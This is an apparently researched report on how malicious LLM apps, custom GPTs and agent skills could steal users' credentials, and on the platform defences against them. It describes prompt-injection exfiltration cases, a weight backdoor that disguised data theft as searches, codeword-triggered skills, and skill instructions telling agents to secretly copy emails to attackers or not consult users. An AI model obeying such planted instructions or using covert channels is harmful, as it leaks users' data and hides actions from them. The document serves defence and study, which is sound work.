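Builders can't open users' conversations on ChatGPT, so a malicious builder needs the app to send a user's password somewhere the builder can read it. An operator that controls where apps can send data can therefore prevent the theft even after the user has typed the password.

Simon Willison's blog collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes many leaks of this kind. Willison argues that an assistant becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents the attack, and outside communication is usually the easiest to remove without making the assistant much less useful. An app with a hidden routine comes with its own malicious instructions, so the platform operator can only restrict what the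 app reads and where it sends data.

### Four ways out

| Route | What the operator can see | What the operator can block |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's own server | Every request that leaves the platform, but not what the server does with it | Unapproved servers, and fields that the tool doesn't need |
| Links and images in a reply | The full text of the reply | Images from unapproved sites, and suspicious links |
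| Search and retrieval requests | The search terms and the addresses that the app opens | Addresses that the model has composed itself |
| Background network services | Traffic from the machines that run the app's code | Any service that the code doesn't need |

The builder's own server is the simplest route, because the app contacts it anyway. The budgeting app sent account details this way, inside a request for exchange rates.

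Captured data can also leave through images, which is a less obvious route. When a chat window displays an image from an outside site, the user's device requests it without a click, and the requested address can contain data from the conversation. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw of this type in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an office agent. It could email the user's own inbox without approval, and opening one of these emails could leak data because it loaded outside images.

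A link to a fake sign-in page works only if the user clicks it, but the password they enter there never passes through the platform. The operator therefore has to block the link before the user sees it.

Search tools contact outside sites by design. Back-Reveal, the weight backdoor that stole saved profile details, disguised its requests as searches. In September 2025, a researcher found a similar weakness in the workplace software Notion, whose search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms. Hidden text in a PDF could make Notion's agent use that tool to send client data to an outside site. Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses.

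Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes an unintended channel through which data could leave the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI fixed the problem on February 20, 2026.

### Why theft is hard to spot in normal traffic

Many honest apps send personal data to outside servers. In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026) measured how much custom GPTs could send. Of the 343,122 GPTs in two collections, one of which they gathered in April 2024, only 8,192 (2.4%) had an action, OpenAI's name for a connection to an outside service. An operator could therefore concentrate on the few apps with actions.

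An action defines fields for the model to fill in, such as a city or an email address. The researchers could reliably extract the fields of 5,286 GPTs, which gave them 44,102 fields in total. They trained a classifier to sort these into 83 types of personal data and one non-personal type, and it classified 15,392 (35%) as personal.

The largest category of personal data, with 5,083 fields, was vague fields that could capture a user's whole message or conversation, and another 779 fields were for passwords. The study did not separate bank passwords from other passwords, and its classifier makes some mistakes, so the password count does not measure attempted thefts. A filter that flagged every field for personal data would flag more than a third of the fields, and most of the GPTs that use them may be honest.

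Privacy policies are little help in telling malicious GPTs from legitimate ones. One study found that 792 GPTs (15%) fully disclosed the personal data they collected, but 753 of these collected none, leaving only 39 that collected personal data and had a complete policy. GPTs that handled financial or payment information were especially likely to have missing, broken or irrelevant policies.

Carrillo and colleagues also built three test actions to see what data reached the server. One had a field for the user's original request, with an instruction to mask sensitive details such as names, but the model sent the full message unmasked. Another had many fields for a job applicant's details, and the model tried to fill all of them from what the user had written. In the third, a weather action, the server received a location only if the user had typed one. Three tests are too few to give rates,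 but they suggest that the data sent depends mainly on the fields the builder defines and what the user types.

Zhang and Pei, who built Back-Reveal, make four recommendations for operators:

- Restrict web tools to approved sites, and limit how much each tool can send.
- Inspect tool calls for long unreadable strings and for data taken from session memory.
- Separate the tools that read private memory from those that send data out, so that an agent needs explicit permission to use both in one task.
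- Check where a downloaded model came from, and test its tool calls for backdoors as well as its text.

Zhang and Pei derived these controls from the failure of the filters they tested, which checked the text returned by the attacker's server but not outgoing requests. They did not test the controls themselves, but other researchers have since measured some similar ones.

### Approved destinations

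An operator can list the servers that an app may contact and block every other request. Ordinary software can enforce the list, so a malicious prompt can't override it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began to reach personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, also sets fixed limits on outgoing requests. It doesn't stop planted instructions from reaching the model, and it makes ChatGPT less useful, so OpenAI recommends it only for people at elevated risk. Willison welcomed the mode but took it as a sign that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

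A list of approved sites doesn't prevent theft if an attacker can receive data through one of them. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent that works with the user's files, could contact only certain sites, including Anthropic's own developer service. In January 2026, researchers showed that an attacker could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account there. The default list in Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, included a site where anyone can record incoming requests. Salesforce's list contained an expired domain, which researchers registered and used to receive the data. An operator therefore has to consider who can receive data at each approved site, and keep checking who owns the site.

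The Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting outside tools, has no field for how sensitive the data sent to a server may be, according to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026). The paper also points out that a valid security certificate proves only that the connection has reached the named server, and a criminal's server can have one too. The server supplies the list of its tools, and the assistant typically makes all of them available to the model, including any that the server adds later. An operator that approves a server should therefore record which tools and what kinds of data it has approved, and review the server again when its tools change.

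Intermediaries are harder to deal with. Carrillo and colleagues found that many GPTs connect to services such as Zapier, which can pass one request to several others, so approving Zapier could mean approving every service it connects to.

### What a request contains

An operator can also limit what each request may contain. The exchange-rate tool needs only two currency codes, but a tool with a free-text field can send whatever the model writes. Carrillo and colleagues therefore suggest automated checks that discourage builders from defining overly broad fields.

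Even a narrow field can leak a little information, because the model chooses what to put in it. The most that one request can reveal, in bits, is:

information per request ≤ log₂(number of different requests allowed)

If the exchange-rate tool accepts 150 currencies, a request can use any of 150 × 149 = 22,350 ordered pairs, so each request can carry about 14 bits. A 16-digit card number contains up to 53 bits, so in theory four requests could be enough to leak it, and the operator would see only valid currency codes.

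Anthropic designed Claude's web tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, which should have stopped the model from writing private data into an address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher had used this to learn a user's name, home city and employer from the links Claude followed. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

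Limiting the number of requests slows this kind of leak. For exchange rates, the operator can prevent the leak entirely by downloading the full table once a day, so that the model has nothing to choose. This wouldn't work for a tool that has to answer a specific question from the user.

### Separating reading from sending

An app is fairly safe if it lacks either access to private data or a way to send data out. Many useful tasks need both, such as forwarding an invoice to a manager. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) presents a system in which the model can arrange such a task without seeing the full invoice or sending it itself.

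When a tool returns the invoice, a trusted program called the gateway stores it and gives the model a reference number and a short summary. The summary might include the supplier, the amount and the due date, but it replaces details such as account numbers with meaningless tokens. The model then proposes to send the referenced invoice to the manager. The gateway adds the user's identity and other details to the proposal, and calculates a code from the complete request:

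h = HMAC(k, request)

HMAC is a standard function that uses k, a secret key the model doesn't have, to compute a code that changes if any part of the request changes. A policy program approves or refuses the request identified by that code. A separate program, the executor, then recalculates the code and sends the invoice only if the codes match and the approval is recent and unused. If a malicious app changes the recipient after approval, the codes no longer match and the executor refuses the request.

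Hiding data and controlling actions prevent different harms. Ma and Schmid tested their system, SecureClaw, and four others on AgentLeak, a test that counts private data appearing in an agent's final answers or internal messages. The unprotected system leaked in 94% of cases and SecureClaw in 3%. Faramesh, another defence, stopped every attack in a separate test of harmful actions, but on AgentLeak it leaked as often as the unprotected system. Many of the leaks were in messages between agents, so not all would reach a thief, but each put private data where a later request could pick it up.

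SecureClaw's gateway protects data that tools return. A password that the user types into the chat would need the same kind of protection before the model received it.

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates apps from one another. Each app runs in its own process with its own copy of the model and its own memory. If an email app needs a file from a storage app, it has to go through a central program, which passes on the request in a fixed format and asks for the user's permission. A malicious email app therefore can't read the user's files without the user knowing.

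This separation would not stop the budgeting app, because the app asks for the password itself and sends it through its own tool. Wu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that take place within a single app.

### Tracking where data may go

Information flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the label before the data goes anywhere. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, state the rule as follows. Data with label c₁ may go to a destination with clearance c₂ only if:

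c₁ ⊑ c₂

The symbol ⊑ means that the policy allows data at the first level to flow to the second. In an example from Li and colleagues, a plan loads the user's bank details and then emails them. The bank details are labeled "financial", but the email app has clearance only for "personal" data, so ACE rejects the plan before any of it runs.

ACE follows the plan-then-execute approach and makes its outline plan without looking at the installed apps. It then matches each step to an app, checks the flow of data, and runs each app in its own restricted environment. This order matters because Li and colleagues had found three ways for a malicious app to get around IsolateGPT's protections, using either the app's output or its description. All three failed against ACE. But ACE depends on the user to label every data source, and it can't detect a leak of data the user has mislabelled.

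CaMeL, another design from 2025, has one model plan the task and a second read untrusted data. An interpreter runs the plan and restricts where each value can go. *SPA* (2026) applies flow control to agents that retain information between requests, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to cooperating agents.

These designs stop nearly all attacks on standard tests, but some of them also prevent a lot of legitimate work.

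| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | None without the user's permission; 7.6% of 1,598 led to a permission request | As many as an unprotected system |
| ACE | 0 of 1,054 | 75% |
| SPA | 0 of 949 | 29%, compared with 53% without flow control |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 61%, compared with 70% for an unprotected system |

The rows come from different tests and models, so they don't show which design is best. ACE's score is also lowered by ordinary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong app, so not all of the missing 25% is due to its security measures.

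SPA shows most clearly why usefulness falls. With flow control on, it rejected about 53% of the plans, usually because a plan used the output of an untrusted tool as an input to a more sensitive one. Paying a bill can work this way, since the amount and the payee's account number come from the bill, so the rule that blocks forged bills also blocks genuine ones. Without flow control, SPA let through only four attacks, but all four were in banking tasks.

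*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) confirms that the flow checks provide much of CaMeL's security. When they were off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded on one model, even though CaMeL still kept its two models separate. Turning the checks on stopped every attack but made the system much less useful. That loss of usefulness may be avoidable, since the paper's own system, Randori, achieved nearly perfect security and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

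*AutoDojo* (2026) generated new adaptive attacks against CaMeL, and very few succeeded, although such attacks had defeated most of the prompt-based defences against injection.

Some of the remaining failures reflect how the tests are scored more than weaknesses in the designs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports a system that blocked every attack except one, a recommendation for a different hotel planted in a hotel's reviews. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted the review, and the test counted the quote as a successful attack.

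Another failure is more serious for banking. If a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a document, and those instructions include a payment, the payment is what the user asked for. *The LLMbda Calculus* considers such cases a limit of flow control in general, because several independent systems have trouble with the same ones. A flow rule can check where data comes from and where it goes, but not whether the user would still agree to the payment if they knew the document was fraudulent.

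### Asking the user

A platform can ask the user for permission before it sends anything. In the IsolateGPT tests, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded on the unprotected comparison system. On the protected system, 7.6% led to a permission request with a warning, and the user's response determined whether the attack succeeded.

Users may not stop many of these attacks. Willison describes an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid developers approving a programming agent's actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. If IsolateGPT's users refused as rarely, about 6.6% of the attacks would succeed (0.076 × 0.864). They might refuse more often, because IsolateGPT's requests had warnings and people may take more care with a bank password than with a command on a test project.

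Anthropic calculated that its automatic reviewer would have blocked 89% of the same commands. In a test it commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models with this reviewer on. Anthropic sells the product, and Willison would like more independent confirmation. Still, asking people to approve every step seems a poor use of their attention, and an operator could ask for approval only when the data is unusual or especially sensitive.

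According to Check Point Research, ChatGPT's approval request for a GPT action shows both the destination and the data. But Carrillo and colleagues consider users' view of the data too limited, and recommend a preview that users can edit before anything leaves the platform. A user could then delete a password that appeared in a request for exchange rates.

### When the builder's server is approved

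A list of approved destinations would stop the budgeting app from sending the stolen details to an unknown server. A careful builder would therefore register the exchange-rate server with the platform and have it return correct rates. The operator would then have a good reason to approve the server, and the list would allow every request to it, including those carrying the stolen details.

Strict limits on the tool's fields would still help, because an exchange-rate tool needs only currency codes. But the builder could get around these limits by giving the app a tool with a legitimate reason to accept free text and account details, such as one that sorts transactions or looks into missing payments.

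Flow control depends on the same decision. If the operator clears the server only for public data, the platform should refuse to send it anything from a conversation about the user's bank account. But a server that sorts transactions needs clearance for financial data, and the policy then allows the platform to send it an account number, even if the server saves the number for a thief. More detailed labels could allow transactions but forbid passwords and one-time codes, if the platform can tell them apart.

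Separating permission to read data from permission to send it has a similar limit, because the app needs both to do its advertised job. Asking the user for approval may not help either. A user who has just entered account details to trace a missing payment expects the app to send those details somewhere and will probably approve the request.

The operator can still refuse to send certain details to any builder's server, even an approved one. Card numbers have a check digit and a limited range of lengths, so software can recognise most of them unless the app has disguised them. Passwords have no fixed format, and a one-time code looks like any other short number. To catch these, the operator would have to check whether the app had just asked for one in the conversation.

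## What has been found in deployed app stores

Since 2024, researchers have searched hundreds of thousands of LLM apps and agent skills for malicious behaviour. They have found phishing links, skills that steal passwords and a few hidden triggers. No confirmed case among them matches the budgeting app's hidden theft of a bank login.

### Rule-breaking apps in the stores

Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, collected 786,036 apps over five months from six stores, mostly from OpenAI's GPT Store. They compared the apps' descriptions with their instructions, searched for toxic language using a dictionary of 31,783 words, and chatted with apps to see how they behaved.

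Their finding closest to credential theft is that 1,366 apps collected sensitive personal information in violation of their own privacy policies. This is 0.17% of the apps, but the researchers could not check most of them. To see what a GPT sends to an outside service, they needed the list of fields in its action, which they obtained for 5,498 GPTs. If all 1,366 apps came from that group, about a quarter of the apps they could check broke their own policies.

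A broken policy is weak evidence of theft, though. Hou and colleagues note that builders often supply only the policy of whatever outside service they use, so a mismatch may just be due to carelessness. Another 616 apps could help with phishing or writing malware, but these mainly endanger people other than their own users.

*GPTracker* (2025) collected 755,297 custom GPTs over eight months. A language model scored the GPTs, and people then reviewed the results, identifying 2,051 misused GPTs, about 0.27% of the total. Misuse here covers ten kinds of forbidden activity, a much broader category than theft from users. For example, the study tested how readily these GPTs answered inappropriate questions.

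They also checked the web addresses that GPTs displayed using VirusTotal, a service that combines results from many security scanners. They found 50 malicious domains on 446 GPTs. VirusTotal labelled 33 of the domains as phishing, 28 as malware and 2 as spam, and some fell into more than one category. These counts do not separate fake bank pages from other phishing. A builder may not know that a site they link to has become malicious.

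Some builders of misused GPTs got past OpenAI's review by writing harmless descriptions, connecting outside services or using links that redirect to another site. An attacker can change where a redirect leads after the review.

### Apps that imitate popular ones

A thief also needs users, and can attract them by copying the name of a popular app. In *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024) took the names of 1,000 top apps and generated variations with 14 techniques, such as changing the punctuation or adding a word, as in "Canva Pro". They found more than 5,000 GPTs with such names. They counted 3,509 apps with imitation names and 9,575 cases of cloning, where one app copies what another does, across the six stores that Hou and colleagues surveyed.

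In a sample, 18.7% of the imitation-name apps and 4.9% of the clones behaved maliciously. These figures combine phishing, malware, fake content and aggressive advertising, so the share that steals credentials is probably lower. The researchers' definition of imitation is also loose. In a trial search based on ten popular apps, 106 of the 206 matches were for an app called Python, which shares its name with a programming language that any coding app might mention.

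Clones matter for hidden routines because a small addition to a copied prompt is easy to overlook. Xie and colleagues measured how closely two apps' instructions match:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The study treated a similarity score based on this distance as a sign of copying if it was between 0.95 and 1. If an attacker copied a 5,000-character prompt and added a hidden 200-character instruction, the copy would score 0.96. The score would reveal the copying, but someone would have to read the added text to find the routine.

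### What the store surveys could not see

Researchers can find an instruction backdoor by reading the app's instructions or by triggering the backdoor in conversation. Hou and colleagues obtained instructions for only 7.3% of the apps they collected.

| Store | Apps collected | Share with instructions obtained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 663,119 | 3.5% |
| FlowGPT | 34,345 | 72.7% |
| Poe | 16,544 | 36.6% |
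| Coze | 51,918 | 2.9% |
| Cici | 13,060 | 0% |
| Character.AI | 7,050 | 25.8% |

Even the high figure for FlowGPT is less useful than it looks, because builders there choose whether to publish their instructions, and a builder with a hidden routine has a reason not to. In the GPT Store, the researchers had to extract instructions by interacting with the apps, which was slow because they kept within OpenAI's usage limits.

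Conversation is not much better at finding rare triggers. The *GPTracker* researchers recorded 28,464 conversations, so even if each was with a different GPT, they talked to fewer than 4% of the GPTs they collected. If a share p of ordinary messages would start a hidden routine, the chance of starting it at least once with n messages is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a hidden routine runs only when a message mentions a missing payment, and one message in 1,000 does. A tester who sends ten ordinary messages has about a 1% chance of triggering it, and would need to send about 3,000 for a 95% chance. The surveys are therefore reasonable evidence about apps that misbehave openly, but they provide almost no evidence of how many apps contain hidden routines.

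### The fake "Plus 5.6" model

In September 2026, the security company Huntress reported a custom GPT on ChatGPT's real website that led people to malware. According to *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026), people who searched Google for "chatgpt" saw a sponsored link to the GPT, which was called "Plus 5.6" and looked like an official version of ChatGPT. It told them that the model had limited availability and gave them a link to a "backup domain".

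The link opened a page that imitated a security check from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from automated traffic. To prove they were human, visitors had to paste a command into their computer. This trick, called ClickFix, often gets past security software because victims run the command themselves. In this case, the command led to the installation of a genuine program signed by Canon, which the attackers used to load a remote access trojan. The trojan let them monitor the computer, copy data from it and record through its camera and microphone.

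Zorz (2026) reports in *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* that Huntress had responded to at least 40 incidents that began with the fake security check, but confirmed that only two of them came through a custom GPT. Palmer gives the figure of 40 without this detail, so readers could think the GPT caused every infection. OpenAI removed the GPT by September 25, but the attackers soon created another.

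The campaign fits a 2024 warning by Antebi and colleagues that users would trust a link from a GPT because they trust OpenAI. But the campaign did not involve a hidden banking trigger. The GPT showed its false notice to anyone who tried to use it, so one test message could have exposed it. The GPT sent victims elsewhere and did not ask for bank details. The attackers could later have used the trojan to steal a bank login, but neither Zorz nor Palmer reports that they did.

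Criminals have used other pages on AI companies' websites in the same way. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a July 2026 campaign in which attackers disguised a page on Claude's website as a download page for Claude's desktop app. The campaign hit more than 29 organisations. In another case, a shared Claude conversation was disguised as an Apple support guide. A victim followed its instructions and installed malware that stole browser cookies, saved credentials and cloud service keys.

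Browser cookies can include session tokens, so this kind of malware could threaten a bank account even if the victim never mentioned the account to a chatbot. But these pages were not LLM apps, and Huntress does not report any losses from bank accounts.

### How malicious skills work

A skill can do more damage than a custom GPT when its scripts run on the user's computer with the user's permissions. Studies in 2026 examined these skills, made mostly for programming agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

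For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community registries that did not vet submissions. An automated search for suspicious patterns picked out 4,287 of them. The researchers ran each one in an isolated environment that contained fake keys, and recorded which files it opened and which servers it contacted. They reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

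Some of these skills attack through code. One, called math-calculator, contained a script that gave the attacker remote control of the user's computer. Once the agent runs such a script, the attack no longer depends on how the model responds to it. The most common technique was to download a program from another server and run it. This keeps the malicious code out of the skill and lets the attacker replace the program at any time.

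Other skills attack through the instructions they give the agent. One email skill told the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of messages without asking or telling the user. Another told the agent not to use its tool for asking the user questions. A scanner that looks only for harmful code would miss both instructions, and an agent may follow them even though a person who read the file would probably object.

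Liu and colleagues found 84% of the malicious elements in the skills' main instruction files and only 8.5% in scripts and other executable code. Instruction files can also contain commands for the agent to run, so the elements found there don't necessarily work by manipulating the agent. Techniques that manipulate the agent or hide instructions from the user made up about a third of the total.

Code attacks also seem to work more reliably than instruction attacks. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to generate 3,757 malicious skills and tested them with a real programming agent in an isolated environment. After up to three revisions, 94.5% of the code attacks passed the test, compared with 75.8% of the instruction attacks and 91.9% of those that combined the two.

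The gap is probably larger than reported. For instruction attacks, the researchers counted a skill as passing whether the agent followed the malicious instruction or noticed it and refused, so the true success rate is below 75.8% if the agent refused any of them. Unlike a script, which does the same thing every time it runs, an instruction works only if the model follows it.

### A few attackers behind many skills

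One publisher made 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Each impersonated a different brand, and together they covered 15 industries, including financial services. All 85 contained the same 26 lines of reassurance, such as "Your credentials, your choice", and installed a program from the attacker's server.

This publisher also strongly affects the study's other results. Liu and colleagues describe two types of attacker, one that steals data by running remote code and another that takes control of the agent through instructions. Few skills did both, but nearly all of the publisher's 85 skills ran remote code, so the division partly reflects how one attacker works.

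Guo and colleagues found even more concentration among 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub, a popular skill marketplace. Two of the 50 accounts that published the skills were responsible for 81% of them. Most of the skills belonged to one campaign to steal cryptocurrency. About 86% presented malware as a required program, often as a variant of "openclaw-agent", which the agent then had to download and run.

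Guo and colleagues' collection method may exaggerate the concentration. They started with skills named in public reports and then looked for others by the same accounts, so they were more likely to find more skills by known attackers than to find new attackers. They also recovered skills that marketplaces had already removed. The 703 skills are therefore a record of past attacks, and dividing them by the size of ClawHub would not give the risk of installing a malicious skill today.

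*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) scanned 134,934 skills from three live marketplaces, including ClawHub. A small language model picked out the passages in each skill that most influenced its internal calculations, and a larger model judged whether any were malicious. Two researchers then reviewed 359 of the flagged skills.

The reviewers confirmed 131 skills as malicious, including 48 on ClawHub. Another 80 were security-testing tools that did not attack their own users, 27 were false alarms, and the reviewers could not agree on the remaining 121. The confirmed malicious skills make up about 0.1% of the collection. This is probably an underestimate, because the method missed nearly half of the planted attacks in a laboratory test and did not focus on malicious scripts.

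Other counts are much higher. Guo and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk, which found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 ClawHub skills, or about 1.9%. The studies used different definitions and covered different periods, and the marketplaces are changing quickly. When Liu and colleagues checked again later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January. None of these rates applies directly to ChatGPT's plugin directory, because the studies covered community marketplaces.

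### Mostly developers' keys

Of the 131 malicious skills that Etteib and colleagues confirmed, 49 made little attempt to hide their purpose, and some had words like "stealer" in their names. The other 82 posed as useful tools. Of those 82, 35 were designed mainly to steal credentials and other secrets, and 34 to install malware. The rest disabled safety controls, spied on conversations or gave the attacker some other form of control.

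The credential-stealing apps mostly searched for private keys, configuration files and logins for cloud services. One posed as a tool that prepares software for release. It gathered all the project files that might contain secrets and uploaded them, without asking for confirmation, to what it called "team shared storage". Stolen files like these could let an attacker take control of a company's servers, but they do not normally contain the developer's bank password.

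Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Some skills looked for access tokens for Anthropic and GitHub, a site where developers store code. Their list of targets also includes 114 instances of email addresses and 108 of passwords. They do not identify any of the passwords as bank logins.

A few of the skills Etteib and colleagues found come closer to personal finance. Three shared a server and used a finance theme as cover for stealing keys, and another group of four was involved in payment fraud. A cryptocurrency trading assistant sent its user's personal information to an outside server. A stock-analysis skill routed its requests through a server the attacker controlled, which let the attacker see which shares the user asked about and possibly intercept session tokens. Encryption between the agent and the data provider could prevent some of this, but the attacker would still see where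 the requests went.

It makes sense for attackers to focus on keys, because most people who install these skills are developers, and keys are often in files with predictable names, where a script can find them without talking to anyone. The way researchers test skills may also contribute to the pattern. Liu and colleagues planted fake developer keys as bait and started each skill with requests written by a language model, so a skill that gradually persuaded someone to type in a bank password would have had no real user to persuade.

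### Hidden triggers in real skills

The skill studies provide some of the first evidence of hidden triggers outside the laboratory. Liu and colleagues found undisclosed features in 115 of their 157 malicious skills, and 18% of those features were conditional triggers. Two skills did nothing malicious until they received a codeword through the agent's hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in its work. The codeword was therefore closer to the meaningless strings used in backdoor research than to a topic a user might raise.

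The tests could easily have missed other malicious skills. Liu and colleagues ran each skill three to five times, with a limit of 60 seconds. They later reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious, and 93% contained triggers that had never fired during the test. If the sample is representative, about 3,850 of the 4,130 had behaviour that the researchers never saw.

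Most of that behaviour could be harmless, since legitimate programs also contain code that runs only under certain conditions. But 1.9% of the sample were real attacks that took several sessions to unfold. At that rate, the full group would contain about 80 more malicious skills, which would raise the confirmed total by half. The budgeting app would probably have been missed too, because its routine can stay dormant for months.

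### Is there a documented banking case?

Hosted LLM apps, hidden triggers and stolen financial details have all appeared in the real cases, but not together. "Plus 5.6" was a hosted app with no known hidden trigger. The two skills that waited for a codeword ran on the user's computer and have no known link to banking.

Criminals have used ChatGPT's name to steal financial details without building an LLM app. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes emails that told recipients to update their payment method to keep their ChatGPT subscription. The links led to pages that collected card numbers, names and addresses. On May 5, 2026, Microsoft detected 4,500 of these emails, nearly all sent to people in South Africa. The wider campaign sent as many as 100,000 emails in one day. An attacker who can reach that many people by email may see little reason to build a budgeting app and wait months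 for a victim.

A theft through such an app could also go unrecognised. The bank would see a login with the correct password, while the platform operator would see a conversation about a missing payment but not the withdrawal that followed. Unless the victim connected the conversation to the withdrawal, the bank would probably record the case as ordinary phishing.

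## Reviewing apps before and after publication

A platform operator can see much more of an app than the researchers who surveyed the stores could. It has the builder's instructions, knows which account submitted them and can record the requests the app sends. It can check the app before publishing it and at any time afterwards.

### Four kinds of check

Reading an app's instructions and code can reveal a hidden routine without triggering it, but the malicious part may be tiny. Liu and colleagues found a copy of a legitimate skill that had 487 lines instead of 484. The three extra lines had the agent run a "backup" script, which silently uploaded the user's files to an outside server. A reviewer reading the whole skill could easily miss them, but if a program compared each submission with existing skills, the reviewer would have only those three lines to read.

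In a test conversation, a reviewer poses as a user and watches what the app asks for. This works even if the builder has disguised the instruction or the routine is in the model's weights, as long as something in the conversation triggers the routine.

Reviewers can also run the app in isolation with fake data, as Liu and colleagues did with skills. For a banking app, a reviewer could enter an invented account number and password, then search the outgoing requests for them. A cooperating bank could also set up decoy accounts. If anyone tried to log in to one, the reviewer would know that the details had leaked, even if the app had encoded them before sending them.

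Checking the builder's identity shows who is responsible for an app but not what the app does. It is most useful against repeat attackers, who made most of the malicious skills in two of the studies described earlier. If an operator can link a new account to a publisher it has already removed, it can reject all of that publisher's apps at once. But a criminal can still use a stolen identity or take over an honest builder's account.

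### What the platforms say they do

When OpenAI launched its store for custom GPTs in 2024, *Introducing the GPT Store* described a way for users to report GPTs, in addition to human and automated review. OpenAI now says it may check a GPT automatically before the builder can share it widely. Builders with personal accounts can verify themselves with billing details or a web domain.

Plugins, which are replacing custom GPTs, go through a longer review process. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, builders must verify their identity as a person or a business and prove that they control the server's web domain by placing a code there. OpenAI then scans the plugin's skills, its description and its tool definitions, which include each tool's name, purpose and inputs. Builders must fix some problems before submitting, while others can go to the review team for a decision.

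If the plugin has a server, the builder also supplies a test account, a video, and examples of five requests the plugin should handle and three it should decline. These examples can show that a plugin works, but they are poor evidence that it is safe, because a malicious builder would choose requests that avoid the trigger. The builder's server could also detect the test account and disable the hidden routine whenever a reviewer logs in.

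OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* says that the company "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", but doesn't promise that a person will read every plugin. OpenAI keeps the definitions of a server's tools but no copy of the program behind them. If the budgeting app were a plugin, OpenAI could find the rule about missing payments in its skill, but couldn't read the code that saves the stolen details.

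Some of OpenAI's rules make apps easier to review. The directory doesn't accept plugins with lifecycle hooks, the automatic commands that activated the two codeword skills described earlier. Builders can still distribute such plugins for manual installation in OpenAI's Codex desktop app. OpenAI also requires builders to list each operation as a separate tool and forbids general-purpose tools that could run operations the reviewers never saw.

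Anthropic reviews software for its directories at submission and afterwards, and its terms let it test the software. Its directory of connectors, which link Claude to outside services, contains "verified" and "community" entries. Anthropic says verification is not a security audit, but a user who sees only the "verified" label could easily assume it is.

### How many test conversations are enough?

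The rule that limited the store surveys applies to reviewers too: n independent tests all miss a routine with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of conversations that start it. At p = 0.001, 1,000 tests miss it 37% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) = 2,995 tests

OpenAI requires eight examples, but even eight randomly chosen tests would have less than a 1% chance of finding the routine.

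A reviewer who guesses the right subject needs far fewer tests. If the routine starts in one in five banking conversations, p rises to 0.2 and 14 tests are enough. Testing 20 sensitive subjects this way, from missing payments to tax refunds, would take 280 conversations, less than a tenth of the number needed without guessing. A language model could play the user in most of them.

The calculation assumes that each test has an independent chance of setting off the routine, so 14 versions of the same question don't count as 14 tests. The conversations also have to last long enough for the app to ask for something.

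Guessing the subject that triggers a hidden routine doesn't help when the trigger is a meaningless string or a date. An operator can test for date triggers by giving the model a later date, but this doesn't change the clock on the app builder's server.

### Why most alerts are false

A program that scans every submission has the opposite problem. Because malicious apps are rare, even a small error rate on honest apps produces more false alerts than correct ones. If a scanner catches a share r of m malicious apps and wrongly flags a share f of h honest ones, the share of its alerts that are correct is:

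r × m / (r × m + f × h)

Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Suppose that a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

0.95 × 157 / (0.95 × 157 + 0.01 × 98,223) ≈ 149 / (149 + 982) ≈ 13%

The scanner would raise about 1,130 alerts, and seven out of eight would be false alarms. If each alert took half an hour to check, reviewers would need more than 560 hours.

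Most current scanners wrongly flag far more than 1% of honest skills. *MalSkillBench* (Guo and colleagues) tested 12 scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills presumed honest. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) later tested its own scanner, SkillLite, on the same collection. The last column below applies each scanner's results to a registry with 157 malicious skills among 98,380.

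| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Honest skills flagged | Alerts that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 0.4% |
| SkillLite | 86.9% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% |

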